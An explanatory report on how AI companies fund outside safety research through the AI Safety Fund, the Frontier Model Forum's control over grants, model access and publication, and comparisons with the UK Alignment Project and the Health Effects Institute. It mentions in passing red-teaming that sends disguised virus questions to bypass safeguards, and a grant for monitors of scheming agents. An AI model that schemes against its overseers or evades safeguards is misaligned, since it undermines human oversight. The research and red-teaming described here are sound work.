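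Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is the $160 million for Resolution, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the rest depends on how well the organization recruits and how much computing power it needs. Resolution expects to pay well above academic salaries, though it won't match the shares that the leading AI companies give their staff. The average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round, around $470,000, could not pay many people at those rates for long.

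Two of the fund's philanthropic partners give more through their own programs than they could have given to the fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Schmidt Sciences made 27 safety grants totaling $10 million in 2025 and would give $20 million in 2026. It also lists $35 million in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances. These figures are rough, and the bulletin's $400 million estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is about 14% above Coefficient Giving's own total. The AI Safety Fund isn't among the 11 funders in the bulletin's table, perhaps because it currently has no open call for applications.

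The fund's $10 million was about what a government might ordinarily spend to start a new research program. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes £8.5 million (about $11 million at the time) of grants for "systemic" safety, which covers the risks that arise when hospitals, banks or energy companies come to depend on AI. The first phase offered £4 million for around 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, so its typical grant was smaller than the fund's.

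The fund's founders have also put larger sums into other programs. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million that UK AISI has raised for its Alignment Project. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on the economic effects of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The fund alone therefore understates the companies' support for outside research.

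### What a small fund can buy

An obvious criticism of the fund is that companies this rich have paid too little for outside scrutiny of their products. Resolution argues more broadly that "the enormous difference in capital" between non-profits and the leading AI companies has long held back safety research, because the companies build their systems with more resources and faster feedback. It doesn't single out the AI Safety Fund, but $3.2 million a year could hardly have narrowed that difference.

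The best reply is that small grants can pay for public goods, which many people can use without using them up. Suppose a benchmark costs $500,000 to build and would save each of six companies $150,000 in testing. No company would build it alone, but if all six split the cost, each would pay about $83,000 to save $150,000. SecureBio's virology test, which companies and outsiders can share, is close to this ideal.

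This is a good argument for a pooled fund, but it doesn't show that $10 million is enough. In the example, a company that refuses to pay can still use the finished benchmark. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay, which is why public goods usually get too little money. Reflection AI has used the virology test but is not a contributor to the fund. One would expect a small pool if the companies were holding back.

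The argument is also weaker for research that improves mainly with scale. To halve the margin of error in a trial, researchers need about four times as many participants. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, and a fund that makes grants of under $500,000 would struggle to pay for a much larger one.

How much a grant matters also depends on the recipient's other funding. FAR.AI, a second-round grantee, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An average grant from the fund would be less than 2% of that, and FAR.AI might have done the same research without it. A grant probably made more difference to the newly founded Institute for Decentralized AI.

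More money would not have produced proportionally more research. Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that its own staff shortage limits its grantmaking more than anything else. A fund ten times the size would have needed more reviewers and capable applicants.

However, the AI Safety Fund turned down about 90 proposals in its second round. Funding them all at that round's average grant would have cost about $42 million, or five hours of Alphabet's R&D spending. Many of them may have been weak, but ten more grants would have cost only $4.7 million. The Frontier Model Forum has not said how many of the rejected proposals its reviewers considered good enough to fund.

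## What control the companies have over grants and grantees

A funder can control outside research by setting its topics, choosing projects, controlling access to what the researchers study, approving publication and deciding who gets the next grant. When Meridian ran the AI Safety Fund, the companies set its general subject and controlled access to their own models, but Meridian, a separate organization, awarded the grants. Since mid-2025 the companies' own industry body has managed the fund, so they could now influence all five decisions, though it is much harder to tell whether they have.

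### The promise of independence

The AI Safety Fund told applicants in all three of its open calls that it was independent of its funders. It added that critical views of the funders "will not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds".

Under this promise, criticism would not disqualify an applicant, but the fund did not say that evaluators would ignore the criticism. The promise also applied only to winning a grant, so it did not protect a grantee who later wanted to publish an embarrassing result. In its April 2024 notice of the invited round, Meridian Prime described the fund's administration as independent but did not mention critics.

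Applicants to the open calls also had to be eligible under the fund's conflict of interest policy and confirm that they could sign its standard grant agreement. The fund linked to both documents in the calls but did not summarize their terms. Conflict of interest policies usually call for people with a personal stake in a decision to step aside. For example, an evaluator who works for Anthropic should not judge a proposal to test Anthropic's models. The fund's policy probably covered applicants' own ties as well, because the fund listed it among the conditions for applicants.

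A grant agreement usually specifies who owns the data and whether the researcher needs permission to publish. A funder that may read a paper 30 days before publication can point out errors and prepare a response, while one that may also refuse permission can stop the paper from being published. A standard agreement therefore doesn't necessarily protect researchers, since it can either guarantee the right to publish or restrict it. The Forum did not say in its December 2025 announcement whether the second-round winners had signed Meridian's agreement or a new one.

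### The advisory committee

The companies planned from the start to have a role inside the fund. In the launch statement, the Frontier Model Forum said that an advisory committee would support Meridian's work. The committee would consist of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience.

Company experts could be useful on such a committee because they know which tests their employers already run and which attacks they see in practice. But if the committee scores proposals, an engineer from Google could mark down a project that might embarrass Google. A biased member can do only limited harm if the committee just explains technical questions to the administrator.

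Neither the Forum nor Meridian named the committee's members in their announcements, or set out any powers beyond advising on how to share results.

In October 2023, the Meridian Institute had described a more powerful body, an advisory board that would guide the fund's "strategy and priorities". This may have been a mistake, because a day earlier the Forum had used almost the same sentence about a board that would advise the Forum, not the fund. The Forum later promised on its website that a global advisory board would inform its work, but that page no longer mentions one.

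Evaluators may have worked separately from the committee. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls have a footer left over from a May 2024 draft of "terms of reference" for what appears to be a technical review. Terms of reference set out a group's tasks and powers, so Meridian was probably drafting rules for its reviewers between the two rounds. If Meridian finished them, they would show whether company staff could score proposals.

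### Who runs the fund now

Each voting member company appoints one director to the Frontier Model Forum's board, according to the tax return republished by Siviq. The Forum listed the following board members in its annual report.

| Company | Representative's post | Named contributor to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML | No |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs | Yes |
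| Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Meta | Director of AI Policy and Governance | No |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Yes |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy | Yes |

The transfer therefore gave Amazon and Meta a say in overseeing a fund to which neither is known to have contributed. The four philanthropic partners, which did contribute, have no seat. They gave their money to a fund run by a charity, and an industry body now manages what is left. The fund did not say in its transfer notice whether the partners had agreed to the change.

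The Forum also has not said who approves individual grants or whether the board votes on them. The board may leave these decisions to Meserole and his staff. If it does vote, the companies almost certainly have a majority. The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024 lists five voting board members, apparently Meserole and one representative from each of the four founding companies. Four of the five are listed as independent, but in US tax filings this mainly means that the organization does not pay them or do business with them, so an OpenAI executive can qualify.

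The companies could influence grants even without a vote, because they pay for the Forum's staff. The Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 fiscal year. If all six members paid the same fee, the Forum would lose about $500,000, a sixth of its income, if one left. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, each member must commit to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years, so in principle a member can't leave immediately over an unwelcome grant. For the founders, that period ended in July 2026 if it began at the Forum's launch.

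The Forum has its own conflict of interest policy, under which board members sign a statement every year and some disclose their financial interests and family ties. Such disclosures could reveal that a director's husband owns a company applying for a grant. The most obvious conflict is that every company representative works for a company whose models grantees may test. This is already public, and the policy does little about it. The Forum also had no whistleblower policy in June 2024, though it had hardly any staff then and was still writing its basic rules.

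Competition among the members offers some protection to research on a single company, but less to research that all of them dislike. If Anthropic wanted to stop a study that made its models look dangerous, its five rivals on the board would have little reason to help. But all six might want to avoid research that could lead to expensive regulation or show that a safeguard they all use doesn't work.

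### Setting the topics

The companies chose the fund's general subject at its launch, and Meridian wrote the detailed calls. Even while Meridian ran the fund, the Frontier Model Forum described the fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum. The transfer strengthened this existing connection.

Two of the three calls were on biology and cybersecurity, which are also subjects of the Forum's own working groups. The third, on AI agents and synthetic media, was further from the Forum's program. All three were limited to technical research. A study of whether Google had followed its own safety policy before releasing a model, or of how chatbots affect employment, would almost certainly have been ineligible. Yet the Forum requires its members to support both third-party evaluations and "independent studies on the societal impact of frontier AI". The fund's calls provided for third-party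 evaluations but largely left out studies of societal impact.

Applicants had some freedom within these limits, since the fund welcomed proposals outside its lists of priorities. This freedom may shrink under the Forum, which plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The Forum's staff will probably ask the companies what counts as a bottleneck.

There is a good argument for asking companies what research they need, since their safety teams know which tests they lack and a benchmark that no developer uses has little effect on safety. When the AI Safety Fund announced the transfer, it presented the Forum's ability to respond to "emerging AI safety priorities" as an advantage for this kind of reason, but it did not say whose priorities it meant. A company may want a better test for biological risk because it already has to manage that risk, but not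 want a better test of whether its chatbot manipulates customers. Asking companies what they need would miss the manipulation test.

### Choosing the projects

When Meridian administered the fund, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade an outside organization to reject it, unless company experts had a formal role in the selection. Now the company helps govern the organization that administers the fund. This makes quiet influence easier, because a director could raise a concern in an ordinary conversation with the staff.

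It isn't clear how many of the second-round grantees the Forum itself chose. The Forum wrote in its annual report that it awarded the grants in November 2025, but the Institute for Decentralized AI had its award by early October, so at least one decision came earlier. Meridian may have picked some or all of the winners before it closed and left the Forum to complete the paperwork.

The list of winners does not suggest a preference for flattering research. Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents and FAR.AI's study of models under attack could both embarrass the companies. But no project title mentions a company or one of its models, and the Forum has not published the rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether more pointed projects were turned down.

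The Forum may have more money left to give than the original $10 million suggests. It calls the fund a $12 million initiative in its annual report, consistent with the "over $10 million" it has cited elsewhere. The two rounds cost about $9.2 million, so up to $2.8 million could remain before administrative costs, enough for almost six grants of the average second-round size. The Forum has not said whether it will award this money through an open call. If it approaches researchers itself, as the fund did in the first round, critics will have no open competition to enter, so a promise not to reject them for their views will be of little use.

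That promise may no longer apply. The Frontier Model Forum did not repeat it on the fund's page in August 2026 or in its announcement of the second-round grantees. The Forum could still treat critics fairly, but the statement that the fund is "independent of its funders" is no longer accurate, because four of the funders appoint directors of the organization that runs it.

### Access to the models

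The companies' most direct power over grantees comes from their terms of use, which apply regardless of who runs the fund. Because the fund focuses on deployed models, researchers can work as ordinary customers, but they are then subject to terms that each company writes and can change. These terms commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which many red-teaming projects set out to do.

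If a team sends a chatbot 5,000 disguised questions about dangerous viruses, the company's monitoring software may flag the questions and close the account, even if nobody at the company knows about the research. If getting the account back takes two months, the team loses a sixth of a one-year grant period. The company can also withdraw an old model, and outsiders then can't repeat tests they ran on it.

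The fund offered money in its calls but no special access to models and no exemption from the terms of use. The Forum does not require its members to give such access either. Members must show that they support third-party evaluations, but the membership criteria do not require them to let evaluators test without restrictions.

Companies can choose to give researchers more access than ordinary customers get. In the laboratory trial with novices, participants used models without the usual safety classifiers, which probably required the companies' cooperation. This access makes for a better test, but it also gives the company more control. An ordinary customer can start a test without telling anyone, but a researcher who needs the classifiers turned off has to explain the project to the company first, and the company can refuse.

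The transfer could help grantees whose accounts are suspended, because the Forum's staff know people at all six member companies and could ask them to restore access. Meridian was probably less able to do this. But a grantee who depends on such favors has another reason not to annoy the companies.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more formal solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies for two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow certain rules. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. The technical one would protect those researchers from having their accounts suspended. Researchers need both, because a company that promised not to sue could still stop their testing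 by suspending their accounts.

The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers, so a company can't switch off its monitoring for anyone who says their questions about viruses are for a study. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside organizations, such as universities, help decide which researchers qualify, and that they give people a fair way to appeal a suspension. They considered the companies' own researcher access programs an inadequate substitute, partly because these programs are not independent of the companies' interests.

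*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes standard reports for AI flaws, company disclosure programs that include a safe harbor, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so a researcher who reports it only to OpenAI may leave Google's users exposed.

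The Forum's members already have a partial version of such a system among themselves. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outside researchers aren't parties to it, although the Forum says it wants the arrangement to support collaboration with others over time. Now that the Forum manages the fund, it could pass one grantee's discovery to all six companies, which would be a benefit of the transfer, but it has not said that it does this.

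A safe harbor would cost the companies little compared with a new round of grants. It would also help researchers who take no company money, including those whose work the fund would never support. But the companies would give up some of their discretion over who may test their products.

### Approving publication

In April 2024, Meridian Prime promised that the results of the first round would be available on the fund's website. Later calls for proposals made openness the default, with an exception for dangerous details.

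A funder could misuse this exception by delaying an embarrassing result with a review meant to catch dangerous information. Outsiders who can't see the result would be unable to tell why it was delayed. When the Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that the bacterial benchmark was waiting for such a review, it did not say who was carrying it out. For the laboratory trial, a Forum representative sat on the board that authorized publication.

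Clear rules could separate the two purposes. Reviewers might have 60 days to object, and only to specific passages that would help an attacker. The researchers would then remove those passages and publish the rest. In most cases, they could report that a model gave dangerous help in 40% of tests without printing its answers. If a funder still objected to publishing the percentage, the objection would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

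The companies have already discussed which results the public should see. In March 2025 the Forum published a brief on its member companies' preliminary views, which set out three levels of disclosure for information from biological safety evaluations: public, limited to trusted experts, and private. The brief covered both the risk of giving away dangerous knowledge and "attention hazards", the risk of alerting people to a danger they might otherwise have overlooked.

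Concern about drawing attention to a danger is a much broader reason for secrecy than concern about giving people instructions. Almost any report that a model is good at something dangerous draws attention to that danger, so a strict version of the principle could justify withholding the test's main result. The Forum has not said that its grantees must follow the brief, but it now funds outsiders who produce the kind of results its members might prefer to share only with trusted experts.

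### Deciding on the next grant

Funders can influence researchers without interfering with their papers, because most researchers will need another grant. One-year projects increase this pressure, since a team whose money runs out in December may have to apply for more in the summer, before it has published anything from the first grant. The fund has supported work by both SecureBio and Nemesys Insights more than once, so a grantee could realistically return to it for more funding.

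The fund's small size limits this power. A well-funded group such as FAR.AI hardly needs the fund's money, and a good research group that has angered the companies could apply to Coefficient Giving instead. A new organization that relies on a single large grant is in a weaker position.

The Forum runs the AI Safety Fund and says it also supports research through "direct funding to grantees." A group that loses its good standing with the Forum could therefore miss out on both sources of money, and perhaps on paid work for the companies themselves.

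### Power and its use

None of these arrangements is evidence that a company has blocked a grant or changed a result. Establishing interference would require a more specific example, such as a strong proposal that the fund rejected after a company complained, or a paper that a funder held back without a safety reason.

Technology companies have cut off outside researchers in other settings. In August 2021 Facebook, now Meta, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. The company said they had collected data in ways that broke its rules, while the researchers said it was trying to silence them. According to an account by the artist Reid Southen and the AI critic Gary Marcus, the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen around the end of 2023, after he had shown that its model could produce near-copies of film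 scenes.

Neither case involved the fund, and Midjourney is not a member of the Forum. But the dispute with Facebook shows why it is hard to prove that a company is using its control over access to interfere with research. When a company's rules forbid much of what researchers have to do, the company can shut out a critic by enforcing those rules, and to outsiders this would look the same as an honest attempt to protect users.

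The fund's best-known result, from SecureBio's virology test, is some evidence against the idea that the companies suppress bad news. The Forum featured the test in its annual report and linked to a *Time* article about it. But a finding that a model is dangerously good at virology also makes the model look capable. A grantee's report that a company's safeguards had failed, or that the company had ignored a warning, would better test whether the companies tolerate bad news.

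## Other ways companies pay for outside safety research

AI companies also pay for outside research by contributing to government-run programs or by awarding grants themselves, often as credits for their own products. In a different arrangement, the US motor industry began in 1980 to split the cost of vehicle pollution research with the agency that regulates it. These arrangements differ in how much control they give companies over topics, grantees and publication.

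### Company money in a government program

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were among the first backers, along with Schmidt Sciences and several public research bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gave the total as £27 million. All of the AI Safety Fund's four corporate contributors except Google therefore also support the British program.

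OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) is roughly a fifth of the total and more than seven times its only recorded payment to the AI Safety Fund. The 60 grants average £450,000 (about $600,000), somewhat more than the fund's second-round average, though the British total may include computing power as well as cash.

Most of this research is less closely related to the companies' products than the work the AI Safety Fund supports. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a way to train AI models with more predictable results. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Projects like these are unlikely to embarrass a particular company, so they are a weak test of how the program would handle a result that one of its backers disliked.

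### How UK AISI chose the projects

Applicants began with a short summary that included up to 500 words on the problem and their solution. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria that every proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver.

More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries, and UK AISI shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team had three to four weeks to improve its plan and budget with help from a "research sponsor" at the institute. A separate panel assessed the finished proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. UK AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because they might favor teams they had coached.

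About seven in eight applicants were rejected at the first stage, based on a short summary. UK AISI had planned to announce the shortlist only a week after the deadline and probably did not expect so many applications. Most shortlisted teams won a grant. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%, compared with just under 11% for the AI Safety Fund's second round.

The British program announced its grants 163 days after the application deadline, about half the time the AI Safety Fund took, but it missed its own target of November 2025.

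### What its backers could influence

OpenAI announced its contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and said that the money would not influence the selection process, but would only pay for more of the projects that had already passed review. Applications had closed five months earlier, so OpenAI could hardly have shaped the first round's topics, though it could have looked at the vetted projects before deciding to contribute.

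The rules gave the earlier backers more discretion. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and other funders to set their own grant terms. Anthropic and AWS had joined before applications opened, so in principle either could have chosen which projects its money supported. It is not known whether either did.

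At least one backer, the Canadian research organization CIFAR, used its own safety program to fund four Canadian projects at $165,000 each for a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

A board of seven outside experts advises on the program's direction. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the British science department (DSIT), names all seven, so outsiders can check them for conflicts of interest. Among them are Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024; Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind; and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants.

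None of this is evidence that an adviser influenced an award, and UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest in its reviews. Outsiders can't make the same check on the AI Safety Fund's advisory committee because its members are unnamed.

The British program gives researchers less assurance that they can publish. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and who funds it. It advised researchers to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. Grantees own what they develop but must give the program a free worldwide license to use it, which the program can extend to others. The license could help a useful safety method reach several companies, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers may publish unwelcome findings.

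### The missing second round

In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, however, UK AISI had said on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. It gave no reason but said it expected to offer other academic grants. No second round was known to have opened by December.

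In October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Evidently, a grant program with a government partner isn't necessarily permanent, even when public spending on AI security is rising.

### Grants from a single company

When a company runs its own grant program, it sets the topics, chooses the winners and decides whether to hold another round. It can also move quickly because it doesn't need other donors to agree.

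In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, partly funded by Eric Schmidt. OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks.

The suggested topics closely matched the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. One was whether a weaker AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the team published a paper on that question the day it announced the grants. A close match makes it more likely that someone at the company will read the results, but it also makes the program vulnerable to changes inside the company. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024.

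OpenAI's non-profit still paid out Superalignment grants that year. But the OpenAI team most likely to use the recipients' work no longer existed, and OpenAI is not known to have held a second round of grants.

Anthropic has paid for outside evaluations directly. In July 2024 it invited other organizations to propose tests of advanced AI models, including tests for the risk levels in its safety policy. Applicants could discuss their ideas with Anthropic's specialists. This is a good way to get a test that the company will use, but it means the company is paying for a test of its own product.

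The Anthropic Fellows Program pays researchers for several months of safety work and gives them computing power and a mentor, usually from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic encourages them to publish and has hired some of them afterward. The program is probably more useful for training new safety researchers than for independent scrutiny of Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer researchers free use of their models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which is enough for many small experiments but not for a large study.

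Amazon Research Awards go mainly to university researchers. Amazon publishes calls on subjects that include computer security and trustworthy AI, and its own staff choose the winners. It gives cash as an unrestricted gift, so the university doesn't owe Amazon a particular result, and usually adds AWS credits. Amazon's control is mostly over who gets the money. After the award, these researchers may have more freedom than the Alignment Project's grantees, whom UK AISI normally pays each month after they report progress.

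### Why credits are worth less than cash

Credits are a prepaid balance that researchers can spend only on the donor's service. On 24 August 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, offered up to $50,000 in credits in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The credits are for Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, which means training finished models further on new examples.

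Thinking Machines suggested several topics but said it would consider any safety project that could use the credits. In one suggested experiment, researchers would train a model to defend computers and then measure how much better it had also become at attacking them. Another topic was how to build safeguards that survive later retraining. The company had recently released open-weight models, so by suggesting this topic it was inviting research into the risks of its own products.

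Credits still tie a project to the donor. A team can't use them to pay salaries or buy computing power elsewhere, and it can study only the models that the service offers. It also has to write its software to work with that service. If the credits run out before the team finishes its experiments, it must buy more from the same company or spend time moving the work to another one.

Credits also cost a company less than their face value. If a company spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges, a $50,000 grant of credits costs it $20,000. The cost is lower still if the computers would otherwise have been idle. The company may also gain a paying customer when the grant ends. Comparisons of donors' generosity therefore shouldn't treat $50,000 in credits as equal to $50,000 in cash.

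Model credits are nearly as good as cash when researchers want to study the donor's own product, as when a team uses credits from Anthropic to test Claude. They are much less useful for comparing Claude with its competitors, because the team also needs access to the other companies' models. Research on open-weight models is easier to keep independent of the donor, since other researchers can download the same model and repeat the experiment on their own computers.

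Credits can also make up a large part of a public program. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and model access to a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and the government will provide £165 million. The companies' contribution could be the larger one, but "up to" sets no minimum, and the credits and access probably cost them less than the stated value. If the initiative builds its work around their models, switching to others later may also be expensive.

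### Sharing the cost with a regulator

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, studies the health effects of air pollution, especially from vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980, and each has traditionally paid half of its core budget. Vehicle and engine makers divide the industry's half roughly in proportion to their US sales.

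Both sponsors needed research that the other would accept. In 1977 Congress had required manufacturers to ensure that new emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks. A reassuring study paid for by the industry would have looked biased, and the industry had similar doubts about studies from the agency writing the rules.

HEI's directors do not represent either sponsor. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired. Both sponsors can suggest topics, but a committee of independent scientists plans the research and selects studies, usually through open competition.

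A second committee, which plays no part in choosing or supervising the studies, reviews the final reports. The separation matters because people who selected a study have a reason to defend it. The reviewers write a commentary on each report's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the report whether or not the sponsors like the findings. HEI does not recommend policies, so its sponsors can accept a result without accepting a new regulation.

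### How HEI handled disputed results

HEI's best-known test involved research it had not originally funded. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted.

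In 1997 the EPA used this study, among others, to justify its first limits on fine particles in the air. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish the data, but it agreed to let an outside team examine the data under HEI's supervision.

HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first compared a sample of the records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the Harvard calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and looked for explanations that the original researchers might have missed.

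The results came out in 2000. The new team found some errors, including one that had cut short the follow-up of some participants, but correcting them barely changed the result. Its estimate was 28%, compared with the original 26%. It also found that the link between pollution and death was weaker among better-educated people, which the original study had not established.

The result was unwelcome to the motor industry, which had paid for much of HEI's work. The political dispute continued, and in 2013 a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same research.

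HEI also had to correct research it had funded. In a study of 90 American cities, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had estimated that deaths rose by 0.41% for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic meter of air. In 2002 they discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had stopped the calculation too early. The corrected figure was 0.27%, about a third lower. HEI had its reviewers examine the new analysis, along with corrected versions of other studies, and published the results in 2003.

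HEI published both the Six Cities reanalysis, which supported the case for regulation, and the software correction, which weakened one estimate that regulators had relied on. Two episodes can't prove that HEI is unbiased, but they are better evidence than a promise of independence. The AI Safety Fund has no comparable episode on record.

### The designs compared

| Program | Who sets the topics | Who selects | What it gives | Who controls publication |
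|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, since mid-2025 | The Forum, whose board consists of company representatives | The Forum, which has not named the people who decide | Cash | Open by default in earlier calls, except for dangerous details |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with named advisers | A panel and a selection board, though funders may add their own scoring | Cash, computing power, staff advice and investment in companies | Decided case by case, partly by funder |
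| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI | OpenAI | Cash, and computing power for student fellows | Depends on OpenAI's grant terms |
| Amazon Research Awards | Amazon | Amazon | Cash and AWS credits | The researcher, with Amazon's encouragement |
| Thinking Machines' grants | The researcher, with suggestions from the company | Thinking Machines | Tinker credits | Depends on the company's terms |
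| Health Effects Institute | Independent scientists, with suggestions from both sponsors | Independent scientists | Cash | HEI publishes the report with a separate review |

### What pooling adds and what it lacks

A pooled fund's main advantage over a single donor is that no one company controls all the money. If OpenAI had dropped out of the AI Safety Fund when it dissolved its Superalignment team, the fund could still have paid its grantees from the other contributions. Grantees can also spend cash from a pool on any company's models. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in Claude has less reason to fear losing funding if the grant comes from a fund with eight contributors than if Anthropic alone can decline to renew it.

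This protection is weaker when all the companies share an interest, such as avoiding expensive new regulations. At HEI, half the money comes from an agency that has to write such regulations, so the companies can't settle a disagreement just by agreeing among themselves.

A public partner also has to answer to people outside the industry. British citizens can request documents from UK AISI's parent department under freedom of information law, though requests can fail, especially where security or commercial secrets are involved. Parliament can also question the department's ministers. The Forum is a private association and has no such obligations to the public.

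The Forum could adopt some of HEI's other protections without government involvement. It could name its reviewers, appoint a separate committee to comment on finished research, and promise to publish every result once it has removed dangerous details. It could also ask its six members to contribute in proportion to their revenue from AI.

UK AISI would be a weaker counterweight to the companies than the EPA is to carmakers, because it cannot regulate AI companies and has relied on their voluntary cooperation to test models before release. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even when it is spending public money.

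## Whether industry grants change what researchers study

Even a grant program with independent reviewers and a guaranteed right to publish has to choose which questions to fund. Industry money can therefore change what a field studies without biasing any results.

Suppose a fund pays for ten studies of whether chatbots help terrorists, and none of whether they make lonely teenagers more isolated. Even if all ten studies are sound, after a few years there will be good evidence about terrorists and hardly any about teenagers. Lawmakers may then assume that the subject with more research is the bigger problem.

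Peer review, plans registered in advance and assessors who don't know which group they are judging make individual studies more reliable. These protections don't help much here because they can't reveal studies that nobody carried out.

### How grants can move an agenda

Funders influence research most visibly through the topics they list in a call for proposals. A team that wants to study how hospitals use chatbots may propose a study of chatbots and viruses instead, if that is what the funder will pay for. But in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how American biomedical scientists responded to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move them even to a slightly different topic. So a call may mostly attract people who already work close to its subject.

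Funders can also shift a field by choosing among researchers who disagree. Suppose 50 applicants think malicious users are the main danger from AI and 50 think careless companies are. A fund that picks ten winners from the first group pays for ten more projects on malicious users without changing anyone's mind. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) call this "industrial selection" and show with a mathematical model that it can mislead a field without corrupting any scientists.

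Self-censorship is harder to detect. A researcher who expects a funder to dislike a question may never propose it, so there is no rejected application to find. Surveys may also miss it because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, respondents may overlook outside influences on their own choice of topics. The AI Safety Fund's promise not to turn down critics could have reduced self-censorship, but only among applicants who believed it.

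Finally, researchers may stay on a subject because they need another grant or because they have already built skills and software for it. Researchers who have spent a year on a biology benchmark will find it much easier to build a second benchmark than to study the labor market, whoever funds the work.

### Biased results in medicine

The best evidence on industry funding comes from medicine, and most of it is about study results rather than research agendas. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

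Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference with the standard checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting.

One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial may show correctly that a new pill works better than a placebo, but doctors still won't know whether it works better than a competitor's cheap pill. Here the company gets a favorable result by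 choosing which question to study, so the change in what gets studied is partly what biases the evidence.

Mixed funding may be better than industry funding alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials with known conclusions. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. This is mildly encouraging for the AI Safety Fund, which pools company and philanthropic money. But 80% is still high, and the difference may arise because companies pay the whole cost when they are most confident in a product.

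### Shifted agendas in other industries

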